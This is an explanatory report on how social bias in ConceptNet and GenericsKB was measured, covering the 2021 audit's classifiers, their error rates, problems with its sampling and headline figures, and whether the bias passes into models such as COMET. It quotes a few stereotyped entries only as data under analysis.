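The stereotype data consisted of 504 sentences about real groups and invented ones, such as "craguils are murderers". Mistral-7B, the smallest of the three models, mostly read negative stereotypes as claims about "all" members of a group and positive ones as claims about "most". When a sentence about a real group began with "people who are" instead of using the group's name as a noun, the most common reading of a negative stereotype fell to "some". A version of the model trained to follow instructions chose "all" less often for real groups, but still favoured it for invented groups with negative traits, even with the "people who are" wording.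 This suggests that the training made the model more cautious about familiar groups rather than about this form of claim.

For real groups, the comparison of negative with positive stereotypes is imperfect because the negative examples came from a dataset of offensive posts, while the researchers generated the positive ones from traditions and culture. The method also measures which words fit together, so a model could favour "all" because prejudiced people write that way. Still, the results match what psychologists found in people, and ConceptNet stores groups under bare nouns like "lawyer" rather than the more cautious wording.

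### What a triple leaves out

Turning a sentence into a triple removes much of what a reader would use to judge it. *Semantic Web technologies and bias in artificial intelligence* gives a harmless example: "cooking food can be fun" becomes (cook food, CapableOf, be fun). The CapableOf relation keeps some of the meaning of "can", but it cannot record qualifiers such as "my brother thinks", "in old films" or "people unfairly say".

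*GeniL* (Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) shows that sentences linking the same group and trait can differ in whether they generalize. "People think the French are very rude" mentions a generalization, "as French they must be rude" endorses it, and "My French friends think I am rude" makes no claim about the French. A program that keeps only the group and the trait would store the same pair, "French" and "rude", for all three.

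Researchers collected over 50,000 web sentences in nine languages, each containing a group and a trait from a list of associations, and asked annotators which sentences generalized about a group. On average, 5.9% did. In English the figure was 7.7%, including 1.6% that mentioned a generalization without endorsing it. The share varied widely between groups, so a program that treated every pairing as a belief would misrepresent some groups much more than others. These percentages apply more closely to collections that programs extract from text, and to any link that records only that two words go together. They are not an error rate for ConceptNet, because its volunteers wrote their statements deliberately.

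Losing the surrounding text seems to be worse for generics than for other sentences. When Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues restored the 20 or so words before a generic, their method became about 20 percentage points better at recognising that the sentence had no quantifier. The same context helped much less with sentences that contained "all", "most" or "some". But it barely changed whether the models read generics as strong or weak claims, so context alone may not stop a model from reading a stereotype as a claim about everyone in the group.

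ConceptNet and GenericsKB store some of this context, but the templates that turn triples into training sentences usually leave it out. One person's joke about lawyers then reaches the model as a plain statement about lawyers in general.

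## How much bias do ConceptNet and GenericsKB contain, and how well is it measured?

In the only audit of the two resources, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2021, Mehrabi and colleagues marked about 4% of ConceptNet's statements about selected groups, and more than a third of GenericsKB's, as favourable or unfavourable. A year later, Kraft and Usbeck surveyed 18 papers on bias in knowledge graphs and listed no other that measured whether statements were favourable or unfavourable. No newer audit of either resource seems to exist.

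These percentages come from classifiers, and the audit's comparison with human judgements suggests that the classifiers are wrong about individual statements much of the time. The percentages also don't measure how much of the two collections is prejudiced.

### How the audit worked

Mehrabi and colleagues started with 321 words from StereoSet, a dataset used to test language models for stereotypes, and added a few that it lacked, such as "Armenian". The final list of 329 has about 160 words for origins, 120 for professions, 40 for gender and family roles, and a dozen for religion.

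They then collected every triple in ConceptNet 5.7 that had one of these words as its subject or object, more than 100,000 in all. From GenericsKB-Best, the smaller edition, they took about 30,000 sentences whose recorded topic was one of the words. Because the classifiers take sentences as input, they converted the triples with the templates that COMET's developers had used. For example, the triple (American, IsA, citizen_of_America) became "American is a citizen of America".

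The name of the group was masked before each sentence was classified. A classifier can itself be biased, and one that associates the word "Muslim" with negative sentences might give a lower score to every sentence containing it. Masking prevents this, but it also removes the information about which group the sentence describes, so a stereotype that depends on pairing a group with an inoffensive trait will look harmless.

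The audit ran each sentence through two classifiers. One was VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool that looks up emotionally charged words and combines their scores into a number between −1 and 1. The audit counted a sentence as positive at 0.05 or above and negative at −0.05 or below.

The other measured regard, which *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced for studying text written by language models. Regard is how a sentence makes people see the person or group in it, whatever its emotional tone. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but shows low regard for XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but shows high regard.

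The overgeneralization score for a group is the percentage of its statements that a classifier marks as negative or positive. If $S_t$ is the set of statements about group $t$, and $S_t^{-}$ and $S_t^{+}$ are the negative and positive ones among them, the scores are:

$$O^{-}(t)=100\times\frac{|S_t^{-}|}{|S_t|},\qquad O^{+}(t)=100\times\frac{|S_t^{+}|}{|S_t|}$$

Disparity is the variance of a quantity across all $m$ groups. For the number of statements, and for the share of negative ones, it is:

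$$D_R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(|S_{t_j}|-\overline{|S_t|}\right)^2,\qquad D_O^{-}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(O^{-}(t_j)-\overline{O^{-}}\right)^2$$

The bars stand for averages over the groups, and the formula for positive statements is the same with the sign changed. Suppose there are three groups, and 8%, 2% and 2% of the statements about them are negative. The mean is 4, the squared distances from it are 16, 4 and 4, and the variance is 24 / 3 = 8. If all three groups had 8%, the variance would be zero. The audit reports both kinds of score because disparity in negative statements is zero whenever every group has the same percentage of them, however high that percentage is.

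### What the audit found

| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Variance in number of statements | 141,538 | 238,277 |
| Variance in share with positive sentiment | 20.4 | 172 |
| Variance in share with negative sentiment | 4.03 | 79 |
| Variance in share with positive regard | 3.74 | 131 |
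| Variance in share with negative regard | 8.74 | 238 |

In numbers of statements, the percentages come to roughly 4,600 and 3,600 triples in ConceptNet, and about 11,000 sentences in GenericsKB by either classifier.

Part of the tenfold gap between the resources probably reflects differences in format and selection rather than prejudice. GenericsKB's sentences are mostly ordinary prose, which gives a sentiment tool more words to score than a ConceptNet triple does. A GenericsKB sentence counted only if the group was its topic, but a ConceptNet triple counted even if the group was only its object, so ConceptNet's total includes many dictionary cross-references that contain no claims about people.

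The similar totals from the two classifiers are weaker confirmation than they look, because the classifiers seem to flag different statements. In both resources, sentiment varies more between groups on the positive side and regard varies more on the negative side.

Standard deviations, the square roots of the variances, are easier to interpret because they show how far a typical group is from the average. The standard deviation for negative regard is about 3 percentage points in ConceptNet and 15 in GenericsKB. For the number of statements per group, ConceptNet has a standard deviation of about 380 and an average of a little over 300. GenericsKB has a standard deviation of about 490 and an average of about 90. At least one group in GenericsKB has around 6,000 sentences, a fifth of all those in the audit, so the overall percentage depends heavily on that group's sentences.

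The disparity formula weights every group equally, however few statements it has. Suppose each group had only five sentences, and the regard classifier had a 20% chance of marking any of them as negative. Chance alone would then produce a variance of 20 × 80 / 5 = 320, more than the 238 that the audit found in GenericsKB. Many groups in GenericsKB must have far fewer sentences than the average, so an unknown part of the measured disparity is noise.

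The same problem affects the extremes. The highest share of negative regard for any group was 17% in ConceptNet and 100% in GenericsKB, and the highest share of positive sentiment was 30% and 80%, respectively. A group with 100% negative regard is more likely to have one or two sentences that happened to be rated negative than hundreds of hostile ones.

In ConceptNet, professions had the largest share of positive or negative statements. Measured by regard, this share averaged 13% for professions, compared with 10% for religious terms, 6% for gender words and 2% for origins. Psychologists had high shares of both positive and negative statements. "Muslim" had a high share of negative sentiment, and "teacher" a high share of positive sentiment. In both ConceptNet and GenericsKB, "Sharia" had mostly negative associations, and "Christian" had a mix of positive and negative ones.

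Kraft and Usbeck summarise the audit as finding no significant gender difference, but the University of Southern California, where the researchers worked, announced that the results showed women "are seen more negatively than men". Neither account cites a statistical test.

### The "38.6% of facts" headline

That announcement, *'That's Just Common Sense'* (Gruet, 2022), has made the highest of the four percentages the best known. Its headline reports bias in "up to 38.6% of 'facts' used by AI", and a subheading says that more than a third of the facts are biased. The article itself is more careful, giving the lower figure of 3.4% for ConceptNet and mentioning that the biases were both positive and negative.

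The 38.6% is a share of the roughly 30,000 GenericsKB sentences about the listed groups. GenericsKB-Best contains just over a million sentences, most of them about things like trees and knives, so the roughly 11,000 that the classifier marked make up about 1% of it. The audit did not cover the other 97%, which may well contain prejudices about groups not on the list. But the audit does not support the claim that a third of GenericsKB is biased, let alone a third of the facts that AI systems use.

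The 38.6% also includes favourable statements, such as compliments to teachers, which few readers would expect "biased" to cover. The paper gives overall totals only for positive and negative statements combined, so readers can't work out from these totals how much of the 38.6% is hostile.

A classifier marked 38.6% of GenericsKB's sentences about selected groups, and 3.4% of ConceptNet's, as either flattering or unflattering.

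### How often were the classifiers right?

A bias measure has poor validity if it measures something other than the bias it is meant to measure, and poor reliability if repeating the measurement gives a different result. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) recommends distinguishing these problems because they have different remedies. A measure with poor validity may still work well for another kind of bias, and one with poor reliability may be based on a sound idea but need better execution.

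To check validity, Mehrabi and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge about 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB. Three workers rated each statement as showing favouritism towards the group, prejudice against it, or neither.

The raters often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for GenericsKB and 0.38 for ConceptNet. By the usual rule of thumb, these count as "moderate" and "fair". Kappa tends to be low when nearly all items belong in one category, which may account for part of ConceptNet's result. Still, the task also seems hard. Sheng and colleagues' annotators reached 0.67 when they rated regard as positive, neutral or negative in sentences written by language models.

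A triple such as (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) gives raters very little context. The raters disagree with one another, so no classifier can match them all, and the figures that follow compare the classifiers with an uncertain standard.

Sentiment labels matched the human labels for 83.1% of the ConceptNet statements and 70.3% of the GenericsKB statements. Regard labels matched them for 75.4% and 60.9%, respectively. These percentages include neutral statements, so a tool that labeled every statement neutral would also match the human labels much of the time.

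Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of statements people called prejudiced that the classifier also flagged. Precision is the share of the classifier's flags that people agreed with. The audit also tested a simple baseline that looks for words from two published lists. The last column of the table, explained below, is recall for prejudice divided by precision.

| Resource and tool | Favouritism: recall | Favouritism: precision | Prejudice: recall | Prejudice: precision | Prejudice: flagged ÷ true |
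|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericsKB, regard | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.809 | 0.333 | 2.4 |
| GenericsKB, sentiment | 0.441 | 0.622 | 0.432 | 0.541 | 0.8 |
| GenericsKB, keywords | 0.268 | 0.643 | 0.276 | 0.539 | 0.5 |
| ConceptNet, regard | 0.436 | 0.383 | 0.698 | 0.342 | 2.0 |
| ConceptNet, sentiment | 0.378 | 0.528 | 0.264 | 0.531 | 0.5 |
| ConceptNet, keywords | 0.201 | 0.556 | 0.105 | 0.470 | 0.2 |

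The regard measure finds most of the prejudice, but the raters saw no prejudice in two out of three statements it marks as negative. The sentiment measure is right slightly more than half the time and misses most of what the raters found, including nearly three quarters of the prejudice in ConceptNet.

### Correcting the percentages

Recall and precision together show whether a classifier's total is too high or too low. The statements it gets right are the true cases multiplied by recall, and they are also the flagged cases multiplied by precision. Setting the two equal gives:

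$$\text{true rate}=\text{flagged rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If regard marks 20% of the GenericsKB sentences about a group as negative, the estimate of the true rate is 20% × 0.333 / 0.809, or about 8%. Regard overstates prejudice about 2.4-fold in GenericsKB and, by the same calculation, about twofold in ConceptNet. Sentiment understates it. If sentiment marks 20% of the sentences as negative, the estimate is 25% in GenericsKB and 40% in ConceptNet. Regard's total for favouritism is nearly right in both resources, but only because its false alarms and misses cancel out.

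The correction assumes that the statements people rated are a fair sample of the resource. Mehrabi and colleagues write that they chose the statements at random but also made sure that favouritism, prejudice and neutral statements were all well represented. They could hardly have done both with ConceptNet, where the overwhelming majority of statements are neutral.

The reported figures confirm that the ConceptNet sample was not representative. Regard marks only 3.4% of ConceptNet's statements as positive or negative, and according to the table people would mark even fewer. Regard and people could therefore disagree on at most about 7% of a representative sample, even if they never marked the same statement, but they disagreed on 24.6% of this one.

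The researchers presumably used the classifiers' labels to balance the sample, since no human labels existed when they selected it. The correction uses both precision and recall, and this sampling affects them differently. The precision estimate is still fair, because precision concerns only flagged statements. The recall estimate is too high, because the sample contains too few of the unflagged statements, where missed prejudices would be found.

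An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of a knowledge base as prejudiced, a third of those flags are right, and 2% of the unflagged statements are also prejudiced. The true rate is then about 2.6%, and the classifier's recall is about 25%. A researcher who draws a sample in which 20% of the statements are flagged will measure a recall of about 81% and calculate a true rate of about 0.8%. The researcher would conclude that the classifier's 2% is more than twice the true rate, when it is actually too low.

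The twofold overstatement in ConceptNet is therefore doubtful, and the true error could even be an understatement. The figure for GenericsKB is more credible because the classifiers flag more than a third of its sentences, so a random sample would contain many flagged and unflagged sentences. The best-supported result for both resources is that regard has low precision, so most of the statements it marks as negative are probably not prejudices.

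A single correction factor also cannot fix the comparisons between groups unless the classifiers make the same kinds of errors, at the same rate, for every group.

### Negative statements that are not prejudice

The results for "british" suggest that error rates differ a good deal between groups. Gruet lists British people among the groups the data is biased against. But some of the negative terms linked to "british" look like dictionary notes, including "bedevilled" and "backpedalling", whose only connection with British people is the double "l". Wiktionary labels words and spellings by region, and these links probably record such labels. Few other origins have a variety of English named after them, so this kind of error makes the British look unusually disliked.

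The negative terms linked to "female" similarly include real insults, but also "cervical cancer", where the link is a medical fact, and "admonitrix", a rare word for a woman who admonishes people. A dictionary that defines the feminine forms of unflattering nouns will produce many negative links to "female", whether or not anyone involved thinks badly of women.

Some negative statements about people are too weak to amount to prejudice. One ConceptNet entry places corrupt politicians in Greece. The literal claim is true of every country, but somebody chose to record it about Greece. Raters could reasonably disagree about such an entry, and the regard classifier cannot distinguish it from a claim that Greeks are corrupt.

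*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) partly solves this problem for the output of language models. It compares generated text with Wikipedia passages on the same subject and subtracts the passage's negative-regard score from the model's. This avoids penalising the model for mentioning, for example, a massacre in a group's history. A commonsense knowledge base has no obvious reference text to compare it with. An auditor could use encyclopaedia articles about the same groups, but these mostly cover history and politics, not what people supposedly do every day.

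### Which groups the list covers

The list of target groups is a further problem. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025), which also drew on StereoSet, labels that dataset's stereotypes as belonging to an American context. The origins the audit covers include African Americans, Native Americans and "White people", but not Roma or Kurds, so any hostile statements about Roma in ConceptNet did not affect the percentages.

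Stereotypes also vary by country. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026) uses a collection of 728 statements that annotators marked as recognised stereotypes, or not, in 37 regions. The statement that Mexicans are lazy and do not get far counts as a recognised stereotype in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China. The audit partly avoids this difficulty, because a classifier can mark a statement as negative whether or not anyone believes it. The difficulty still affects the audit's ratings, because the raters had to decide what counts as prejudice, and the audit paper does not report their backgrounds.

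Several words on the list do not name people. The religious terms include "church", "Bible" and "Quran", and the origins include countries as well as nationalities. ConceptNet's statement that a church is used for brainwashing is hostile to an institution, but it is debatable whether it is also prejudice against Christians.

Other words on the list are ambiguous. "Drawer" is there as a profession, but most everyday statements about drawers are presumably about furniture. "Model" and "cook" are also ambiguous, as are "Turkey", "China" and "Polish" in ConceptNet, which stores its terms in lower case. Statements about furniture and porcelain are mostly neutral, so they lower the overall percentages. The audit could therefore have understated how judgemental ConceptNet's statements about people are, while overstating the prejudice in its statements about the British.

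### Are sentiment and regard good enough?

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that both classifiers produce noisy labels, but defend them because other researchers use them widely, they agree reasonably well with human raters, and they outperform keyword lists. The last claim holds for recall and for the score that combines recall with precision. But the keyword lists are a weak baseline, since they found only a tenth of the prejudice in ConceptNet, and what they did flag was correct more often than what the regard classifier flagged.

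Wide use is also not strong evidence of validity, particularly on material so different from what the tool was built for. Sheng and colleagues trained their regard classifier on 212 sentences that language models had written from openings such as "XYZ worked as" or "XYZ was known for". It was 78 to 79% accurate on 30 test sentences, so a single sentence changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points. They presented this result as a sign that such a classifier was feasible, and described their dataset as not large.

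The classifier was trained on sentences about gender, race and sexual orientation, but the audit applied it to religions and professions and did not cover sexual orientation. The training sentences were also split fairly evenly between negative, neutral and positive. In ConceptNet, neutral statements are by far the most common, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real cases.

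Sheng and colleagues had already found that sentiment was a weak substitute for regard. The rank correlation between VADER's sentiment scores and human ratings of regard, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.69 for sentences about how much people respect someone and 0.54 for sentences about occupations. Descriptions of jobs tend to use neutral words even when people look down on the job. Sheng and colleagues concluded that researchers who rely on sentiment may underestimate bias, and the audit's recall figures for sentiment are consistent with this.

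*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) suggests reporting sentiment and regard together, as the audit does. It also warns that both the regard classifier and human ratings of regard may be biased. Using sentiment and regard together is useful here mainly because the two measures make different errors. If both mark a group as unusually disliked, the result is less likely to be an accident of vocabulary, although the result for "british" shows that this can still happen.

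Regard results from different studies can no longer be assumed to be comparable. They seemed more reliable than sentiment results in 2023, when *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* pointed out that there were many sentiment classifiers, which developers frequently updated, but only one regard classifier, which did not change. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) still uses VADER and regard to study language models, but replaces the original regard classifier with a more advanced version. A new audit with that classifier could produce different results even if ConceptNet had not changed.

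Kraft and Usbeck complain that researchers usually accept a bias measure for knowledge graph vectors as valid if its results match familiar stereotypes, and that few measures come with guidance on how to tell weak bias from random variation. The audit did well on the first point, since paid workers checked its labels and it included results unfavorable to its method. But it lacks the guidance, giving no margins of error and no threshold above which a group's score would be concerning.

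### Would newer detectors do better?

Researchers have since built tools that look for stereotypes more directly than sentiment or regard measures do. None of the published tests uses ConceptNet or GenericsKB, so we can only infer how well the tools would work on them.

Davani and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models to detect generalizations about groups, using GeniL, the collection of web sentences in which people marked such generalizations. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how much precision a detector loses as it finds more of the true cases. A perfect detector scores 100, and random guessing scores about the percentage of true cases, here around 6. The best versions scored about 58 over all nine languages and between 67 and 71 in English, but below 20 in Bengali.

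That is much better than chance but still far from good enough to use without human review. The detectors can also distinguish sentences that endorse a generalization from those that only mention one, which VADER and regard do not do. This would help with an entry that reports what people say about lawyers.

GeniL is also a poor fit for GenericsKB because its detectors identify generalizations by their form. Davani and colleagues deliberately ignored whether the content was positive, negative or a known stereotype. GenericsKB's developers selected for generalizations, so nearly every sentence in it is one, and a perfect detector would flag "nurses help sick people" along with "lawyers are registered menace to society". Davani and colleagues propose combining the detectors with lists of known stereotypes, and an audit of GenericsKB would need a similar step.

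To draw the distinction that the 2021 audit most lacked, Shejole and Bhattacharyya gave their dataset, StereoDetect, a separate class for neutral statements that name a group, such as where a religion began or what a profession earns. They show why this class is necessary with older detectors, one of which labelled "Humans eat food" a stereotype. On a 0-to-1 scale that balances precision and recall, their best fine-tuned model scored 0.90 for recognising stereotypes, while small models given only instructions scored about 0.55 at best.

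The 0.90 score probably overstates the model's performance. The test sentences came from the same sources as the training sentences, with the stereotypes taken mostly from StereoSet and another bias dataset and the neutral facts from Wikipedia. A model can therefore do well partly by recognising Wikipedia's style. ConceptNet's style differs from that of all these sources, and a triple such as (bedevilled, RelatedTo, british) doesn't resemble a stereotype or an encyclopaedic fact.

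False alarms are a persistent problem. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a system in which a language model picks out possible stereotypes, and a second step scores them and removes those that do not describe a trait or behaviour of a social group. The first step flags too much, and the second only partly corrects this. Even so, human annotators were more likely to recognise a stereotype in sentences with higher scores. For an audit, ranking sentences by score may be more useful than giving each a yes-or-no label, because people can check the top of the list and sample the rest.

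Spliethöver and colleagues found the same weakness in larger general-purpose models, the obvious alternative. They used GPT-5.2, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and three small open models to classify whether each of their 728 statements was a recognised stereotype in a given country. All four models labelled too many statements as recognised stereotypes. With English instructions and the United States as the country, GPT-5.2 correctly classified only 13% of the statements that were not recognised stereotypes there.

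The test is hard because every statement in the collection is a stereotype somewhere in the world, and the model ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Newer models may well do better. Most ConceptNet statements an auditor would give them would also be much easier to recognize as unbiased, such as "an American is a citizen of America."

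## Does the bias carry over into generated text?

Models trained on ConceptNet produce prejudiced statements about people. It is much less clear how much of the prejudice comes from ConceptNet, because these models had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. The experiments on generated text don't justify the confidence of the survey *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), which maintains that retrieving entries from ConceptNet makes gender bias worse and gives as examples triples that call doctors male and nurses female.

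### How COMET completes a triple

COMET starts as a general language model. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, took OpenAI's first GPT model and trained it further on triples from a knowledge base. The model receives a subject and a relation and has to write the object. Given "take a nap" and Causes, for example, it should write "have energy". Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

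$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\in o}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $o$ is the object phrase, and $P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each word in it, given the subject, the relation and any earlier words of the object. The sum is small when the model gives the recorded object a high probability. It doesn't depend on whether the triple is true or fair, so the model is trained on a prejudiced entry in the same way as on any other.

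Once COMET is trained, a user can enter any subject, even one missing from the knowledge base, and the model will generate an entry for it. In the ConceptNet version, 59.25% of the triples generated in testing were absent from the training data, and paid workers judged 91.7% of the model's first-choice answers correct. Some of the new triples were only shortened versions of old ones, such as one saying that a doctor can "save life" where the training data had "save person life". But most of the new objects were worded very differently from anything recorded for the same subject and relation.

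Some of this new material comes from GPT's original training text. The only entry about mangoes in COMET's training data was that people use them for salsa, yet COMET wrote that a mango is a fruit. A version that Bosselut and colleagues trained on the triples alone, without pretraining (the earlier training on text), wrote that a mango is a spice. COMET also wrote that doves symbolise purity, without an entry to copy from. If it learned this from ordinary text, it could learn opinions about Muslims the same way.

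### What COMET writes about people

Mehrabi and colleagues gave COMET the 329 target words they had already looked up in ConceptNet. For each word, they kept the model's ten highest-ranked answers for each of its 34 relations, about 112,000 statements in total. They then scored the statements for sentiment and regard, as before.

COMET's output included (mexican, Causes, poverty) and (economist, HasProperty, sexist), as well as the entry linking Muslims to terrorism. For religious terms, the regard classifier marked an average of about 25% of the statements as negative. Across all categories, it marked 21.8% of COMET's statements as positive or negative, compared with 3.4% of ConceptNet's. The table gives the combined share of positive and negative statements in each category.

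| Category | ConceptNet, regard | COMET, regard | ConceptNet, sentiment | COMET, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2.2% | 20.4% | 2.3% | 35.5% |
| Religion | 10.0% | 31.2% | 4.4% | 41.4% |
| Gender | 5.9% | 23.9% | 4.5% | 40.8% |
| Profession | 13.0% | 21.1% | 9.2% | 38.4% |

The classifiers are unreliable, but people also found many of COMET's statements biased. Paid workers judged that 44% of the statements in a sample showed favouritism or prejudice, and 56.5% of those for religious terms. The sample used only the relations CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty.

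The two sets of statements are too different to show that COMET amplified ConceptNet's bias about sixfold. COMET was trained on about 100,000 triples on all subjects, taken from the volunteers' contributions to Open Mind Common Sense. The ConceptNet audit covered only triples about the target words, including many neutral dictionary links. Those links lower ConceptNet's percentages but were not in COMET's training data.

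The audit also made COMET generate ten things that Armenians cause, ten things they are made of, and so on, whereas a volunteer adds a statement about Armenians only if they have something to record. Some relations almost require a negative answer. A vocabulary file for a later COMET model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists HasPainIntensity, HasPainCharacter and NotDesires. If the audited model had these relations too, they would have raised the share of negative statements for every group.

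Lower-ranked answers tend to be worse, and the audit counted all ten equally. When Bosselut and colleagues tested the version of COMET trained on ATOMIC, workers accepted 77.5% of its first choices but only about 56% of its top ten answers. In the audit's sample, which used the top three answers, workers considered only 55.8% of the statements valid common sense, and only 41% of those about origins, such as nationality.

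Some of its answers also look like defaults that it gives for many subjects. *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers* (Nguyen and Razniewski, 2021) trained a larger model, GPT-2 XL, on ConceptNet in the same way and queried it on 10,926 subjects. Its most common answer for Causes was "death", which it gave for 2,504 subjects, or nearly one in four. Another example from the 2021 audit, (policeman, Causes, death), may therefore have little to do with the police. The entry about Muslims is harder to explain as a default answer, because "terrorism" was not among the three most common answers.

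The table suggests that such habits matter a good deal. In ConceptNet, the regard classifier flagged professions about six times as often as origins, but in COMET's output it flagged the two at almost the same rate. The missing dictionary links probably explain part of this change. The rest is what one would expect if COMET filled in blanks in much the same way for every group, whatever ConceptNet contained about it. Testing a few control words such as "chair" would have shown how often COMET's output is negative regardless of subject. However, habits common to all subjects cannot explain why religious terms still stand out.

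### Stories about religions and countries

The second model in the audit writes stories. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, built it because GPT-2's stories were repetitive and logically inconsistent. They trained GPT-2 first on material from ConceptNet and ATOMIC and then on a collection of stories, according to *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (2022). During the second stage, they also trained the model to distinguish real stories from fake ones.

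Mehrabi and colleagues wrote 30 opening sentences with a gap for the target word, such as "People are discussing about XYZ". Filling the gaps produced about 3,000 prompts, from which the model generated about 12,000 sentences. The classifiers marked up to 60% of the sentences for some religious terms as negative, while none of the sentences for others had negative sentiment. In a story about Hindus, the narrator tries to persuade people that Hinduism is wrong and ends up in a fight. The model wrote more favorably about Germany, where people "have a lot of germany skills".

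The extremes depend on very little text. The audit used 3,000 prompts for 329 words, which gives about nine stories, or 36 sentences, per word. One story with four negative sentences can therefore add 11 percentage points to a religion's score, and the audit had only about a dozen religious terms. Much of the range from 0% to 60% could be due to chance.

The prompts also steer the model towards opinions. One begins with people talking about what they think of a church, and the model continued that the church was a bad choice. A request for a story about a lost dog is less likely to produce a negative opinion of a religion. Stories also usually need something to go wrong, so some negative sentences are to be expected whoever the characters are. The audit shows that the model can write prejudiced stories when the prompt steers it towards them, but not how often this would happen in ordinary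 use.

### Is the knowledge base to blame?

Neither audit tested the same model without the knowledge base. For the story generator, the obvious comparison is a GPT-2 trained only on the stories. A comparison for COMET is harder to set up, because a general language model doesn't reliably complete triples until it is trained to. A researcher could train one only on triples about objects and animals and test it on triples about people. Without such comparisons, the prejudice could come from ConceptNet, the pretraining text or, for the story generator, the story collection.

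In the one direct intervention, Mehrabi and colleagues retrained COMET on filtered triples, and the model's scores changed only slightly. This may be because most of the bias came from pretraining, or because the filter missed most of the prejudice in ConceptNet.

Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, went furthest towards separating the two sources. They trained COMET on different combinations of language model and knowledge base, and scored its output for sentiment and regard. The language models were GPT-2 and two sizes of Google's T5, and the knowledge bases were ConceptNet and Wikidata-CS, a set of commonsense statements from Wikidata. Mehrabi was one of the researchers, so the study continues the 2021 work and isn't an independent check on it.

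According to the summary in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* (Kraft and Soulier, 2024), bias increased with the size of the knowledge base. When the smaller T5 was trained on ConceptNet, its statements about Afghans, Indians and prosecutors were more negative than average, while those about teachers, doctors and professors were more often positive. Melotte and colleagues also found that larger language models had more nuanced biases, but were more biased than smaller ones in some categories, such as what religions are useful for. They attribute this to the greater knowledge that larger models gain in pretraining.

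The study therefore partly supports both explanations. The effect of size is the best evidence that a knowledge base adds bias of its own, since pretraining alone would not make the results depend on which triples came afterwards. But the two knowledge bases also differ in design and content. ConceptNet contains the volunteers' jokes and grievances, which could matter more than the number of entries. Because every combination included a knowledge base, the study cannot show how biased the language models were to begin with.

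Kraft and Soulier compared RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two modified versions that include encyclopaedic facts from Wikidata rather than commonsense knowledge. One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a less stereotypical one, so an unbiased model would score 50%. All three models scored between 58% and 59%. On StereoSet, where higher is better, RoBERTa scored 67.1 and the other two scored 65.5 and 66.5.

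A third test, which measures associations between groups and attributes, gave less consistent results. CoLAKE had a much weaker gender bias than RoBERTa, while KEPLER's religious bias was about seven times as strong as RoBERTa's. Overall, the original model's bias neither went away nor grew much. These results give little support to the hope that adding curated facts will make a model fairer, and they are less informative about the effect of adding ConceptNet.

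In *Commonsense or Stereotype*, a student project at the University of British Columbia, Huo, Yu and colleagues tested two models from *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020), one built on GPT-2 XL and the other on BART. Both had learned from an expanded version of ATOMIC. The students took 400 events, such as arguing with a designer, gave the person in each a typically male or female name, and asked about all 51 relations the models support. Each model produced 20,400 answers for each gender.

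The differences were small, but most were statistically significant. With GPT-2 XL, the average positive sentiment score was 0.152 for men's names and 0.131 for women's. The GPT-2 XL version also used more words about money and power for men and more words about the home for women. With BART, answers about women had more family words and more swearing than answers about men.

Because ATOMIC's events are about "PersonX", the models can't have learned much from them about Mary or John. Their associations with those names probably come from pretraining. Words about anger also appeared more often with men's names in the BART version, but with women's names in the GPT-2 XL version. Both versions learned from the same knowledge base, so the knowledge base alone can't explain the reversal. It could come from a difference between the pretrained models, or from chance, since the students compared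 many word categories.

Unlike ATOMIC, ConceptNet names groups explicitly. COMET very likely reproduces some of ConceptNet's hostile entries in its answers, because it is trained to make recorded objects more probable. But the 25% negative regard for religious terms cannot be attributed to ConceptNet, and pretraining may well account for most of it.

### When the output becomes a new knowledge base

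COMET's developers intended it to extend knowledge bases, so a prejudice it produces can become an entry in the next knowledge base. Nguyen and Razniewski built entire knowledge bases from model output. They trained GPT-2 XL and BART on 207,210 English statements from ConceptNet, and separately on Ascent++, a collection extracted automatically from web pages. They then saved the models' ten best answers for each subject and each of 13 relations. This produced four knowledge bases of between 976,296 and 1,420,380 statements each, which anyone can browse or download.

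The new collections cover more everyday facts than ConceptNet does, but they are less accurate. Workers judged 93.6% of a sample from ConceptNet to be typically true, compared with 66.6% for the collection GPT-2 XL generated from it and 72.6% for BART's. One common error was to connect things merely because they often appear together in text. For example, the models generated claims that supermarkets can buy milk and that war desires to kill people. They could easily make the same mistake about a group that often appears in news reports about crime or terrorism.

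Entries that are rare in a knowledge base can also become common in generated text. In ConceptNet, "sock drawer" is the 190th most frequent location. GPT-2 XL gave it as the location of 1,771 different things, making it the third most frequent location in the model's output. Nobody seems to have checked whether insults become more frequent in the same way, but nothing in the method would prevent it.

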